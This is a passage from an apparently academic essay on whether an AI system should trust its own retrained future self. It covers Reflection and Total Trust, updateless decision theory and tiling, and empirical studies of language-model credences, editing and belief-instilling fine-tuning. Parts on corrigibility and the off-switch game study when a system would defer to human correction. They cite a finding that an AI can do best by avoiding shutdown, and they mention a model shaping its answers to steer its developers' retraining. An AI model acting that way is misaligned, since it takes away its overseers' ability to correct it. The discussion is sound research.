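Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, base their theory on the stronger kind of trust. To defer to an expert, in their view, is to prefer to give the expert "power of attorney" over any decision whatever. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Let X be any quantity that depends on how the world is, such as the payoff of a gamble. Write E_P for the system's present estimates and E_Q for its later ones. For every X and every number t, Total Trust requires that

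E_P(X | E_Q(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

So given that its later estimate of X will be at least t, the system's present estimate of X should also be at least t. Case B fails this condition because, given that its later credence in H will be at least 0.95, the system's present credence in H is still 0.6.

Total Trust resembles Reflection with "at least" in place of "exactly", so it allows cases that Reflection excludes. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, adapted here to training, the system has a credence of 0.5 in H. Training will raise this to 0.9 if H is true and lower it to 0.2 if H is false. Reflection fails because the system's credence in H, given that it ends at 0.9, is 1 rather than 0.9. The martingale property also fails, because the expected later credence is 0.55 rather than 0.5. But the later credence will be closer to the truth whether or not H is true, so the system should be glad to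 let its later self decide.

The later system in this example is unsure what its own credence is. If it knew that its credence was 0.9 and how the training worked, it could infer that H was true. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert "modest" and point out that nobody can satisfy Reflection towards an expert they think might be modest. A language model that can be wrong about its own credences seems modest in this sense.

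In the reverse of this example, the later credence will be 0.2 if H is true and 0.8 if H is false. The average is 0.5, which satisfies the martingale property, but the later system will bet on the wrong side every time. A popular revision of Reflection, under which you adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning its own opinions, doesn't exclude this case either. A later system that learned its credence was 0.2 would conclude that H was true, so the case satisfies the revised principle even though the system won't be told its credence.

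Dorst and colleagues think the test for learning that Skyrms and Huttegger drew from Reflection is too strict, because people can learn something and still be unsure exactly what they now believe. They would instead count a change as learning only if the earlier self defers to the later one, in their sense of deference.

A Dutch book argument also supports their condition. A bookmaker can guarantee a system a loss with two fixed sets of options, one offered before the change and one after, each including the option not to bet, if, and only if, the system lacks this kind of trust. A bookmaker who varies the price with the later credence can still profit on average from a system that has this trust. In the example, the system would sell a ticket on H for $0.50 and buy it back for $0.90 or $0.20, which averages $0.55. But anyone who knows the later credence in this example also knows whether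 H is true, so the bookmaker would be using information the system lacks.

For single propositions, Total Trust says that P(H | Q(H) ≥ t) ≥ t, which has the same form as the self-trust theorem for logical inductors. Trust of that kind on every proposition is not enough for handing over every decision. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with three possibilities and one gamble:

| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 |
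|---|---|---|---|
| Present credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Later credences if 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Later credences if 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Later credences if 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| What the gamble pays | 29 | −3 | −13 |

The later self will accept the gamble whichever possibility is true, because it will expect a gain in each case (6.9, 0.3 or 0.6). The present self expects accepting to lose 0.26, so it would rather decline now.

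Trust usually covers only some subjects. People defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. When trust covers a single question, you can trust an expert without satisfying Reflection, even if the expert knows its own credences. The LessWrong post *local trust*, on the same theory, describes an expert, Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75 percent sure, but you should still let her choose for you.

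Suppose a system is about to be retrained, and there are a hundred equally likely possibilities. Its later credence in H is 0.9 in 40 of them, and H is true in 38 of those. Its later credence is 0.7 in 20, with H true in 12, and 0.3 in the other 40, with H true in 10. The later system is overconfident at 0.7, where H is true only 60 percent of the time. Now suppose a ticket that pays $1 if H is true costs $0.65. The present system, whose credence in H is 0.6, would decline it. The later system will buy it in the 60 possibilities where its credence is 0.9 or 0.7. H is true in 50 of those, so letting the later system decide gains an average of $0.11 over the hundred possibilities. Buying only at 0.9 would do slightly better, but the present system can't choose that option today.

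### Reasons to refuse information

Good's theorem assumes that the reasoner is certain it will conditionalize. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this, because people commit fallacies and may suffer strokes, and AI agents can malfunction too.

In Neth's first example, a fair coin will be tossed twice, and Ann can bet on the second toss. A bet on either side wins $1 or loses $2, so with her present credences she would decline. She could look at the first toss before choosing, but this can't help her, because the tosses are independent. She also thinks there is some probability ε that, after looking, she would commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90 percent sure that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then take a bet on which she now expects to lose $0.50. Looking at the first toss therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars.

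In another version the coin has an unknown bias, so the first toss is useful. If it lands heads, Ann should be two-thirds sure of heads next time, and she would gain $0.33 on average from an even $1 bet. But she might overreact and choose a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, on which she should expect to lose $2. If she thinks an overreaction is more than 1/7 likely, she does better not to look. (In Neth's version the overreaction takes her to 0.9, where the two bets are exactly level, so she really has to overshoot by a little more.)

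The same arithmetic applies to the system's gamble. Suppose the system thinks the coming run will probably train it on the test result, as in case A, but has probability ε of implanting disbelief in H instead. Waiting is then worth 0.36 × (1 − ε), which is less than 0.2 if ε is above about 0.44. In that case the system should accept the gamble before the training starts, which it can do even if it has no power to refuse the training.

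Neth thinks that doubts like Ann's explain much ordinary behaviour. Teachers grade without seeing names because they might otherwise give too much weight to a student's previous paper. You might refuse to talk to a manipulative person even if everything they say is true, because you may not respond to it rationally.

Neth also proves that any positive probability of failing to conditionalize makes information harmful for some set of options. The proof assumes that such failures are unrelated to which option is best, which may not hold for a training run. In the example where credence moves to 0.9 or 0.2, the system could not describe the change as conditionalization, but the training moves its credence towards the truth. A system that expects this kind of change has no reason to avoid it.

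### Acting on the original plan

So far the system has decided only whether to leave one choice to a later self. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent would leave all of its later decision-making unmodified. They divide an agent into moments that each make one decision. One moment trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. An agent tiles if its earlier moments trust its later ones. Their agents maximize expected utility and reason with probabilities, so they avoid the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for agents that rely on proof.

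Many agents fail to tile because they update. In a thought experiment known as counterfactual mugging, a being called Omega, which predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45

Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that acts on its updated credences will refuse. But if the agent could edit itself before the toss, it would make itself pay.

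Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance. It keeps using its original credences and treats everything it has since observed, including its memories, as part of a description of the situation it is choosing for. It therefore pays Omega without needing to edit itself.

In ordinary cases this makes no difference. In case A, the best plan by the original credences is to accept the gamble after a positive result and decline it after a negative one, which is worth 0.36. An updating agent would do the same. The best plan and the updating agent's choices differ only when what the agent would do in one situation affects what happens in another.

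Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately. On seeing an observation o, it picks the action a that maximizes

E(utility | the agent does a on seeing o)

where the expectation uses the original credences. This can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues give an example that is close to loss of context. You ask an agent to press a red or a green button, then erase its memory of doing so, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. You explain these payments at the start and don't erase the explanation.

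Let g be the agent's probability that it presses green on the other turn, whatever it does on this one. Pressing green is then worth 10g dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − g) dollars, so red looks better if g is below 1/3. An agent that expects its other self to press red will press red on both turns and miss the $10. This happens only because the agent knows which turn it is on. If it couldn't tell the turns apart, an agent using UDT 1.0 would treat them as one choice and press green. An agent using Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, presses green either way, because it chooses a single plan covering every observation.

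### Why such an agent leaves itself alone

A tiling theorem needs an assumption that the world is fair, because otherwise agents could be penalized just for tiling. It is fair to penalize an agent for walking east, since it can walk another way, but not for running on a program written in C++ rather than Python. Demski and colleagues use an assumption they call Policy Fairness, under which the value of a plan depends only on the outward behaviour it produces.

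Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. Suppose a robot plans to rewire its circuits with a soldering iron so that it will act differently tomorrow. It could instead pretend to use the iron and then choose to act tomorrow as the rewired robot would. The two plans look identical from outside, so under Policy Fairness they are equally good.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because a single calculation fixes the whole plan and the agent never has to trust the decisions it makes at other times. UDT 1.0 is a better test because it decides at each moment while unsure how it will decide at others. For this version they add an assumption called Policy Coordination, which requires that if some plan is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each action in it must also look at least as good when judged alone.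 The button example violates this assumption, since pressing green twice is the better plan but pressing green can look worse on either turn. An agent in that situation would want to modify its other self. Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

That proof gets most of its force from Policy Coordination. Demski and colleagues describe the agent as trusting itself on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. Their third theorem tries to derive the trust from what the agent knows about how it decides. Here is the argument for an agent that could force its later self to take a particular action:

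1. Forcing the action is worth the same as leaving the later self alone, if the later self would have taken that action anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
2. No forced action can beat the best available pair of actions, one for now and one for later.
3. The agent expects that if its later self picks its half of the best pair, whatever that turns out to be, the result will be at least as good as the agent's present estimate for that pair. The paper calls this Faith in Joint Argmax.
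4. The later self's half of the best pair is also the action that looks best to it when it decides alone, which is another coordination assumption.
5. The agent knows that its later self will do whatever looks best to it by the UDT 1.0 rule.

So leaving the later self alone is at least as good as forcing it. As the Vingean principle requires, the agent doesn't need to know which action its later self will take. The theorem also assumes that each modification changes the response to only one observation and doesn't force further modifications.

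An appendix proves a fourth theorem from different versions of steps 3 and 4. One of these versions requires that learning what the agent does in one situation never changes which action is best in another. This rules out the button example more directly, because there, learning that its other self had pressed red would make the agent press red too. Demski and colleagues prefer the third theorem.

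### What the proofs leave out

Demski and colleagues present all four results as sketches and call the limits on self-modification severe. They expect that a better theorem could relax these limits, but not completely. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences.

They have a more serious worry about step 3. The agent may not know what its later self will do, but it has to know how good the result will be, or else overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. (*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online note, claims that the agent can start with an error in this estimate and reduce it by learning.)

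The original credences are also a problem for a logical inductor, because its early prices may be random and there is little reason to follow the plans it would have made then. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post on the same problem, suggests that agents should be able to revisit early commitments when they discover better principles for setting their starting credences.

Demski and colleagues want an updateless agent to act as if it had updated whenever that pays, and they show what this means with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses. Suppose that after tails Omega considers only what you would have done after seeing these particular tosses. You should then estimate the probability of heads, p, and pay if

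−10p + 100(1 − p) > 0

which holds when p is below 10/11. Suppose instead that Omega averages over everything you might have done after any set of practice tosses. You should then ignore the practice tosses and pay, as with a fair coin. They don't yet know how to get this behaviour from an agent whose knowledge changes through thinking, partly because it is unclear what such an agent observes.

Sam Eisenstat proposes treating the inductor's whole list of prices as the observation. If the reasoner learns what tomorrow's list will be, it adopts that list, and today's prices must be the average of tomorrow's possible prices. This builds in Reflection, but the requirement is too easy to satisfy, because a reasoner could meet it by being certain that its prices will never change. Demski and colleagues accept that further constraints are needed. According to Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, a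 limited tiling result exists for a decision theory based on logical induction.

The theorems compare decisions that all use the same original credences, so they don't cover fine-tuning like that in case B. (This is an extrapolation, since the paper doesn't discuss it.) If the developers change the starting credence from 0.6 to 0.95, the later system will plan as though its credence had always been 0.95, and the earlier system would have reason to want it to choose differently. Demski's *understanding trust project update*, from January 2026, describes a follow-up paper that gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This setup seems closer to the situation of a system whose memory or weights may change by accident.

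### Accepting changes made by humans

*Understanding Trust* also applies its definition to an AI system's trust in a human. When a human intends to modify the system or shut it down, the system should not want to prevent this, encourage it or manipulate the human in any other way. Researchers call this property corrigibility. According to the paper, a corrigible system trusts the human in the same sense that a tiling agent trusts its later self.

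Demski and colleagues prove nothing about this case, and say that tiling theorems are a long way from giving practical advice. The proof for UDT 1.0 wouldn't transfer directly, because step 5 relies on the later self choosing by the agent's own credences and goals, and a human may have different ones. Demski has since begun to model something closer to this case. In *Abram Demski*, his profile on the site of the research mentoring programme MATS, he describes two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and asks when one should trust the other.

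*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents an older model in which a system has a reason to accept human control. A robot is unsure what a human wants, and it can stop the human from switching it off, let the human do so, or switch itself off. Neth points out that the argument for deferring to the human relies on information never having negative value, so it depends on Good's theorem.

A small calculation shows how this could fail. Suppose the robot is considering an action that will be worth 1 to the human if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and the robot's credence that it is good is c. Acting without asking is worth 2c − 1. Suppose the human would allow good actions and stop bad ones, except for making the wrong decision with probability e. Leaving it to the human is then worth

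c × (1 − e) − (1 − c) × e = c − e

Suppose a robot believes with probability c that its action is good, and the human who can block it misjudges actions with probability e. If a good action is worth 1, a bad one −1 and a blocked one 0, acting without deferring has an expected value of 2c − 1, and deferring has an expected value of c − e. Deferring is at least as good as long as e is no more than 1 − c. At c = 0.6 the robot should defer to a human who is wrong up to 40 percent of the time, but at c = 0.95 it should defer only if the human is wrong no more than 5 percent of the time. So fine-tuning that made a system more confident in its own actions, without evidence to support the change, would also make it less willing to accept correction.

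Retraining requires more trust than this, because the human's decision about the weights affects every choice the system makes afterwards. A system that cared only about results would need something like Total Trust in whatever the developers produced.

The human may also know less than the system. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows, and finds that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown. More communication never makes the pair worse off on average, but when communication is limited, increasing it can lead the AI to defer less often.

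## Whether language models have credences that change as a learner's would

A reasoner can defer to its later self, or refuse to, only if it has credences now and will have others later. Philosophers can mostly assume this about people. The only probabilities we can read directly from a language model are for the next word, and the probability that a text continues with "yes" is not obviously a degree of belief in anything.

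### From next-word probabilities to credences

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking the model whether H is the case and comparing how likely it is to agree with how likely it is to disagree. They add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more", and do the same for the replies that disagree. Then

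credence in H = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

Suppose a model asked whether H is true agrees with probability 0.45, disagrees with probability 0.30, and otherwise replies that as an AI it can't comment. Its credence in H is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. Without dividing by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing, a model that often declined to answer would appear to have low credence in every claim. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that H", because these also describe the model's own state of mind, and whether such descriptions match its credences is a separate question.

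The definition allows a model's credences to be incoherent. A model could have a credence of 0.6 in H and 0.6 in not-H, which would be a fault in the model rather than the definition. The formula also captures only the beliefs a model reveals when asked, so it fails for a model that can lie. This would matter if a model that expected retraining chose its answers to influence what its developers did next.

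### Whether the number measures a belief

Some researchers doubt that anything inside a language model represents the world. Hofweber and colleagues set that dispute aside and point out that a representation need not be a belief. Someone can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake, but believing it is a mistake unless they really are the chef. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and a false one is defective even if it is useful.

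In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust a model to predict text. Its internal states are useful for this if they improve the predictions, and a false but simple picture of the world might improve them very well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training has no beliefs, so the rules of rationality don't apply to it.

Hofweber and colleagues think later training can make truth part of what a model's internal states are for. This happens if people rate the model's answers partly for truthfulness and developers train it on those ratings. Feeding the model camera images, or training it on text that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect. Raters can only reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues admit, though people's own senses raise a similar difficulty.

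Once a model aims at truth, it should want its credences to obey the probability axioms. Take the model with a credence of 0.6 in both H and not-H. Whichever of the two is true, the squared distances of its credences from the truth add up to

0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52

With credences of 0.5 in each, the total would be 0.50, which is better whether or not H is true. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that violate the axioms, there are others that score better in every possible case.

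Hofweber and colleagues don't extend the argument to changes over time. They can't see what would count as evidence for a model that has no perception, so they deny that conditionalization applies to present models. They regard fine-tuning and editing as changes made to a model from outside, not as its own rational or irrational responses, though its credences must still be coherent afterwards.

The point about evidence seems weakest for text in the context. Hofweber and colleagues allow that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a laboratory report in a prompt looks much like that. The point about fine-tuning is stronger, but it leaves open the main question of what to believe before fine-tuning. Reflection constrains the credences a reasoner has at one time, including those about H and about what it will later believe. Hofweber and colleagues don't discuss Reflection, so this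 is an extrapolation. Nobody blames Christensen's drug-taker for what the drug does, but we can still ask what they should believe before taking it.

It is also unclear whose belief the formula measures. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask whether a model has a single set of beliefs or expresses the beliefs of different characters depending on the context. If a model agrees with H when it writes as a physicist and disagrees when it writes as a sceptic, the formula gives a credence for each context but none for the model as a whole. Anyone comparing a model's credences before and after retraining would at least have to keep the context the same.

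### Agents unsure of their own credences

A model might have credences without knowing what they are. Dorst and colleagues showed that a reasoner like this can sensibly trust a later self while violating Reflection. Zollman and Dorst ask whether such a violation can last in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (2024).

In their example, a woman has a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. If it does, she will find out and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and stay at 0.5. Her expected later credence in heads is

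0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

which doesn't match her present 0.5. After tails, she could work out how the coin had landed if she knew that she wasn't certain of heads. She stays at 0.5 only because she doesn't know this, and thinks it equally likely that she is already certain.

A bookmaker can try to exploit her by buying ten tickets from her today for $5, each paying $1 on heads, and offering to sell one back tomorrow for $0.99. If she accepts, the coin landed heads, and the bookmaker keeps nine winning tickets. If she refuses, it landed tails, and the bookmaker sells her twenty worthless heads tickets for $10. She loses about $5 either way. But she can also infer tails from her own refusal. If she does, she turns down the twenty tickets and no longer violates Reflection. So either the bookmaker can exploit her or the violation disappears as soon as she does something that reveals her credence.

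This conclusion assumes that everyone knows she acts reliably on her credences. If the link between credence and action is noisy, she can't be sure that her refusal wasn't a slip. In one model from cognitive science, a mind with a credence of 0.6 in H answers a question by drawing a few samples, each of which favours H with probability 0.6, and then acts on the proportion that favour H. She could then learn her credence only roughly by watching her own behaviour, and could go on violating Reflection indefinitely.

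Zollman and Dorst think such a lasting violation may be coherent, but they don't claim to have shown it. A sure loss is hard to define for someone whose bets are partly random. A person who is 75 percent sure of heads and 75 percent sure of tails is plainly incoherent, but if her bets are noisy enough, she will sometimes turn down one of the two that together guarantee her a loss. Zollman and Dorst are more confident that the violation is incoherent for a reasoner who always knows her own credences. To violate Reflection in the coin case, she has to start taking seriously a possibility she had ruled out, that the coin landed heads and she failed to notice. A bookmaker can exploit her under every set of rules they consider.

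A language model that samples its replies seems to fit the noisy case unusually well, although Zollman and Dorst don't discuss language models. If the model has a credence of 0.6 in H and can answer only "yes" or "no", it will answer "yes" about six times in ten. When the model later rereads its "yes", that answer doesn't show whether its credence was 0.6 or 0.9. Always picking the most likely reply would remove the randomness, but then a "yes" would show only that the credence was above one half.

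This partly excuses a model for violating Reflection, but not in case B, where the system expects its credence to reach 0.95 because someone has told it about the fine-tuning. It would violate Reflection even if it could read its own credences perfectly. Its defence is still Briggs's, that it has good reason to distrust the change.

### Tests that let a model continue its own data

A learner can't find out about the world by making up data. Suppose a model has read the results for the first 50 of 100 patients in a drug trial and predicts the result for patient 51. It could also invent results for patients 51 to 99, drawing them one at a time from its own predictions, and then predict the result for patient 100. Because the invented results contain no new information about the drug, the prediction for patient 100, averaged over many such runs, should match the prediction for patient 51. This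 is the martingale property again, applied to predictions.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. In the simplest test, a model read 50 random zeros and ones, with a fixed chance of a one (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7), and then continued the sequence. Over the next 25 digits, most models stayed within the range that a matching Bayesian model would produce 95 percent of the time. GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 digits, the models left that range more often.

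The models did worse on other data. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictions in other tests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In a separate test on zeros and ones, as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 read more data, their uncertainty shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would.

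Falck and colleagues concluded that models don't learn from examples in their context in a Bayesian way. But, as they point out, small errors can add up over a long sequence, which may partly explain why the models did worse over 100 digits. The models they tested are also old now, and later results have been mixed. *Martingale Score* cites one 2025 study in which models updated much as a Bayesian would once they had read enough coin flips, and another in which models did not when learning a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation.

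Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, so that each answer became part of the context for the next. Because only a few letters were possible, they could read the model's exact probabilities at each step instead of estimating them from samples. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The shift was much smaller when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given separately.

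Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers summarize the model's uncertainty, because the more its probabilities are concentrated on one option, the more often the same letter appears. If so, the model is a little like Zollman and Dorst's reasoner, who learns about her credence by watching what she does.

The model sometimes levelled off on a wrong answer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78 percent of the time when it answered once in the usual way. When it answered repeatedly, the option it favoured overall was right only 50 percent of the time, though the instructions for repeated answering may explain part of the fall. Adding the five prepared answers brought accuracy back to 78 percent.

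The model's confidence didn't become consistently more reliable either. On CommonsenseQA, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.11 when it answered once to 0.20 with repeated answering and five prepared answers. On TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge test, the same method reduced the gap from 0.25 to 0.13. Kim and colleagues accept that reducing violations of the martingale property makes a model more consistent with itself but doesn't ensure that it is well calibrated.

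### Reasoning that reinforces the first opinion

A model can also change its mind by thinking at length. *Martingale Score* tests whether it tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. A second model, usually GPT-4o, reads the text as the first model reasons and scores how confident it sounds in a claim, from 0 to 1. Over many questions, the researchers then fit a straight line:

change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × starting credence

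The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. A score of 0.1 means that a model starting at 0.8 moves upwards by 0.03 more, on average, than one starting at 0.5.

The researchers scored the confidence expressed in the text because they doubted that next-word probabilities reflect what a model believes, so their measure differs from the one Hofweber and colleagues propose. In a small check, two people's ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. Errors in the starting scores would tend to lower the slope, because a starting score that is too high by accident makes the later change look like a fall.

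The tests covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and decisions about which papers a conference should accept. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per step of reasoning for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped, lowering the average over all subjects and methods from 0.075 with no special instruction to 0.072.

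The slope can be positive even if a model weighs every piece of evidence correctly. Suppose the model is underconfident at first, so that the claims it puts at 0.6 are true 80 percent of the time and those it puts at 0.4 are true 20 percent of the time. Good evidence would then usually push its credences away from the middle, which would make the slope positive.

The link with accuracy counts against that explanation, at least for forecasts. If the models had only been correcting overly cautious estimates, those with higher scores should have ended up more accurate, but they were less accurate. On the trend line for step-by-step reasoning, a model with a score of zero is slightly more accurate than someone who answers 50 percent to every question, and a model with a score of 0.04 is less accurate. The paper describes the link as causal, but it comes from comparing different models, prompts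 and methods, so some other weakness could cause both the higher scores and the worse forecasts. The researchers found no such link for conference papers, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions.

The score also misses some failures that matter for retraining. If every credence rose by 0.1, the slope would be zero, because β₀ would absorb the whole change. If training took every credence to 0.95, as in case B, the lowest credences would rise the most and the slope would be −1. Both changes are entirely predictable, but neither produces the positive slope that the paper reports as entrenchment.

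### Edited facts and trained-in beliefs

The tests so far kept the model's weights fixed while it read or wrote, so violations of the martingale property in them do not show whether the property would also fail across retraining. A model might handle the evidence in its context perfectly and still adopt whatever beliefs its next training run pushed it towards. Well-chosen training data might also give sound beliefs to a model whose beliefs drift in conversation.

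Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned their models to make the early probabilities match the later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. But the training targets were the model's own later answers, so the training contained no new evidence about the questions. Although the model became more consistent within a context, any change the training caused in its credence in an answer was not a response to evidence.

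Model editing is meant to change particular facts in a model, usually by adjusting the weights until a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" produces a new ending, such as "London". Researchers have presented this as a form of belief revision, but Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with that view. One is that the model gets only the prompt and the new ending, with no source or evidence, whereas a person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so.

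It is also unclear what else the model should change. Suppose an edit makes a model believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. They might both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and philosophers have no agreed way to choose. The right conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs, and Hase and colleagues say earlier work on editing did not take this into account. There is also little reason to expect a little fine-tuning on prompts and answers to trigger whatever process a model has for revising its beliefs.

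To measure the shortfall, they built a setting in which the correct revision is known. They generated noisy sentences from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and trained a language model on them from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate exactly which probabilities it would assign after accepting each edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian model's, and its beliefs about related facts often failed to change to match the edit. Hofweber and colleagues add that the language model's probabilities did appear to reflect how inconsistent its training text was, which suggests that they behaved somewhat like credences until someone edited the model.

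Other kinds of fine-tuning can spread a belief much further. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. For each model, they made six training sets with the same events. The reactions in each set reflected one belief about oneself, such as being incapable, or its opposite, being capable. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the replies.

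They then gave each model 96 situations written by clinicians, with six possible replies to each, and recorded which reply the model assigned the highest probability. The training had covered only immediate reactions, so the main test was whether the trained belief also affected other kinds of reply, such as explanations of events or ways of coping with them. On these other questions, the models chose the reply that fitted the trained belief 16.7 percent of the time before training and between 31 and 41 percent afterwards. Training on neutral replies to the same events didn't have this effect.

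The belief also affected tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Models trained to react as if they were incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on factual questions whose answers they knew. Presenting the same sentences as another person's thoughts, or as examples on a therapy worksheet, made the belief spread less but never stopped it from spreading. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 percentage points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 on the worksheet.

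This is close to a real case B. Wu and colleagues trained one version of a model towards being capable and another towards being incapable, and each moved in the direction of its training set. The model's actual abilities did not determine which set it got, so a model that knew it was about to receive the "incapable" set would have no new reason to doubt its abilities.

The study doesn't test the martingale property, though. It measured how often a model picked certain replies, and a rise from 17 to 35 percent in those choices isn't a rise from 0.17 to 0.35 in a credence. The models also didn't always adopt the specific belief expressed in their training data. Those trained to react as if they were unlovable moved more towards seeing themselves as worthless than as unlovable. So a developer who knew exactly what the training set expressed could still have been wrong about how the model would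 change.

### An experiment that would cover retraining

A direct test would measure a model's credences in a large set of claims, retrain it, and measure them again in an otherwise identical context. The setting that Hase and colleagues built would be a good place to start, because researchers can invent the facts and so know which claims are true. (The design below is an extrapolation from their work and the other studies.)

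The researchers would first need claims on which the model is well calibrated. Suppose they trained it on test results like those in case A, but chose claims that the model puts at 0.6 and that are in fact true 80 percent of the time. Positive results would then turn up 70 percent of the time, and the average later credence would be

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

The model would appear to violate the martingale property even though it had conditionalized perfectly. To avoid this, 60 percent of the claims to which the model assigns a credence of 0.6 should be true.

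They would then divide the claims at random into groups and choose the training documents for each group differently. In one group, a test that is more likely to be positive when the claim is true would determine what the documents report. In another, the documents would assert every claim. In a third, a coin toss would decide whether the documents offered mild support for the claim or mild doubt. If the model responded as the systems in the earlier examples did, the results would look like this:

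| How the researchers choose the documents | Later credences | Average later credence | Share of claims true at the highest later credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a test result, as in case A | 0.8 or 0.3 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Always asserting the claim, as in case B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 60% |
| By a coin toss | 0.7 or 0.5 | 0.6 | 60% |

The average would reveal the second group but not the third. To detect the third, the researchers would have to check how many of the claims that ended at 0.7 were true. They would also need to repeat the training with different random starting points, because if a credence moves to 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next on the same documents, the difference is due to chance.

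The researchers could give the same documents to a copy of the model with frozen weights, in its context, along with a note on how they had chosen them. If that copy's credence stayed near 0.6 in the second group while the retrained model's went to 0.95, the problem would be in how training changes the weights, not in how the model evaluates evidence in its context. Adding the same note to the training documents would then test whether a model can learn to discount a biased source while training on it.

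The researchers should also measure the model's credences in claims that none of the documents mention, since Wu and colleagues found that training can change beliefs about things well outside the training material. Reflection concerns what a reasoner expects in advance, so a full test would ask the model before training how its credences would change.

Invented facts would make a test of a model's credences easy to score, but they might be the wrong kind of claim to test. A model has no settled opinion about a fictional river, whereas it may have been trained on thousands of arguments about a real political dispute or its developers' intentions. Further training could affect its beliefs about these real subjects quite differently, and for some of them nobody knows the correct answer.

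## Whether a model can predict what training will do to it

Asking a model before training how its credences will change is useful only if the model can give a sensible answer. A system that corrects for distortion needs the same ability. In the example where the developers may have checked their documents, the system could arrive at 0.86 because it had both the credence it would end at, 0.95, and the probability of a check. A real model would have to estimate both figures or get them from someone else.

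A model might be able to predict how it would answer a prompt today and, after fine-tuning, to describe how its behaviour had changed. It might still be unable to forecast that change before training. The system in case B needs such a forecast to know, while still at 0.6, that it will move to 0.95. Most experiments so far have been about present behaviour or past changes.

### Predicting its present behaviour

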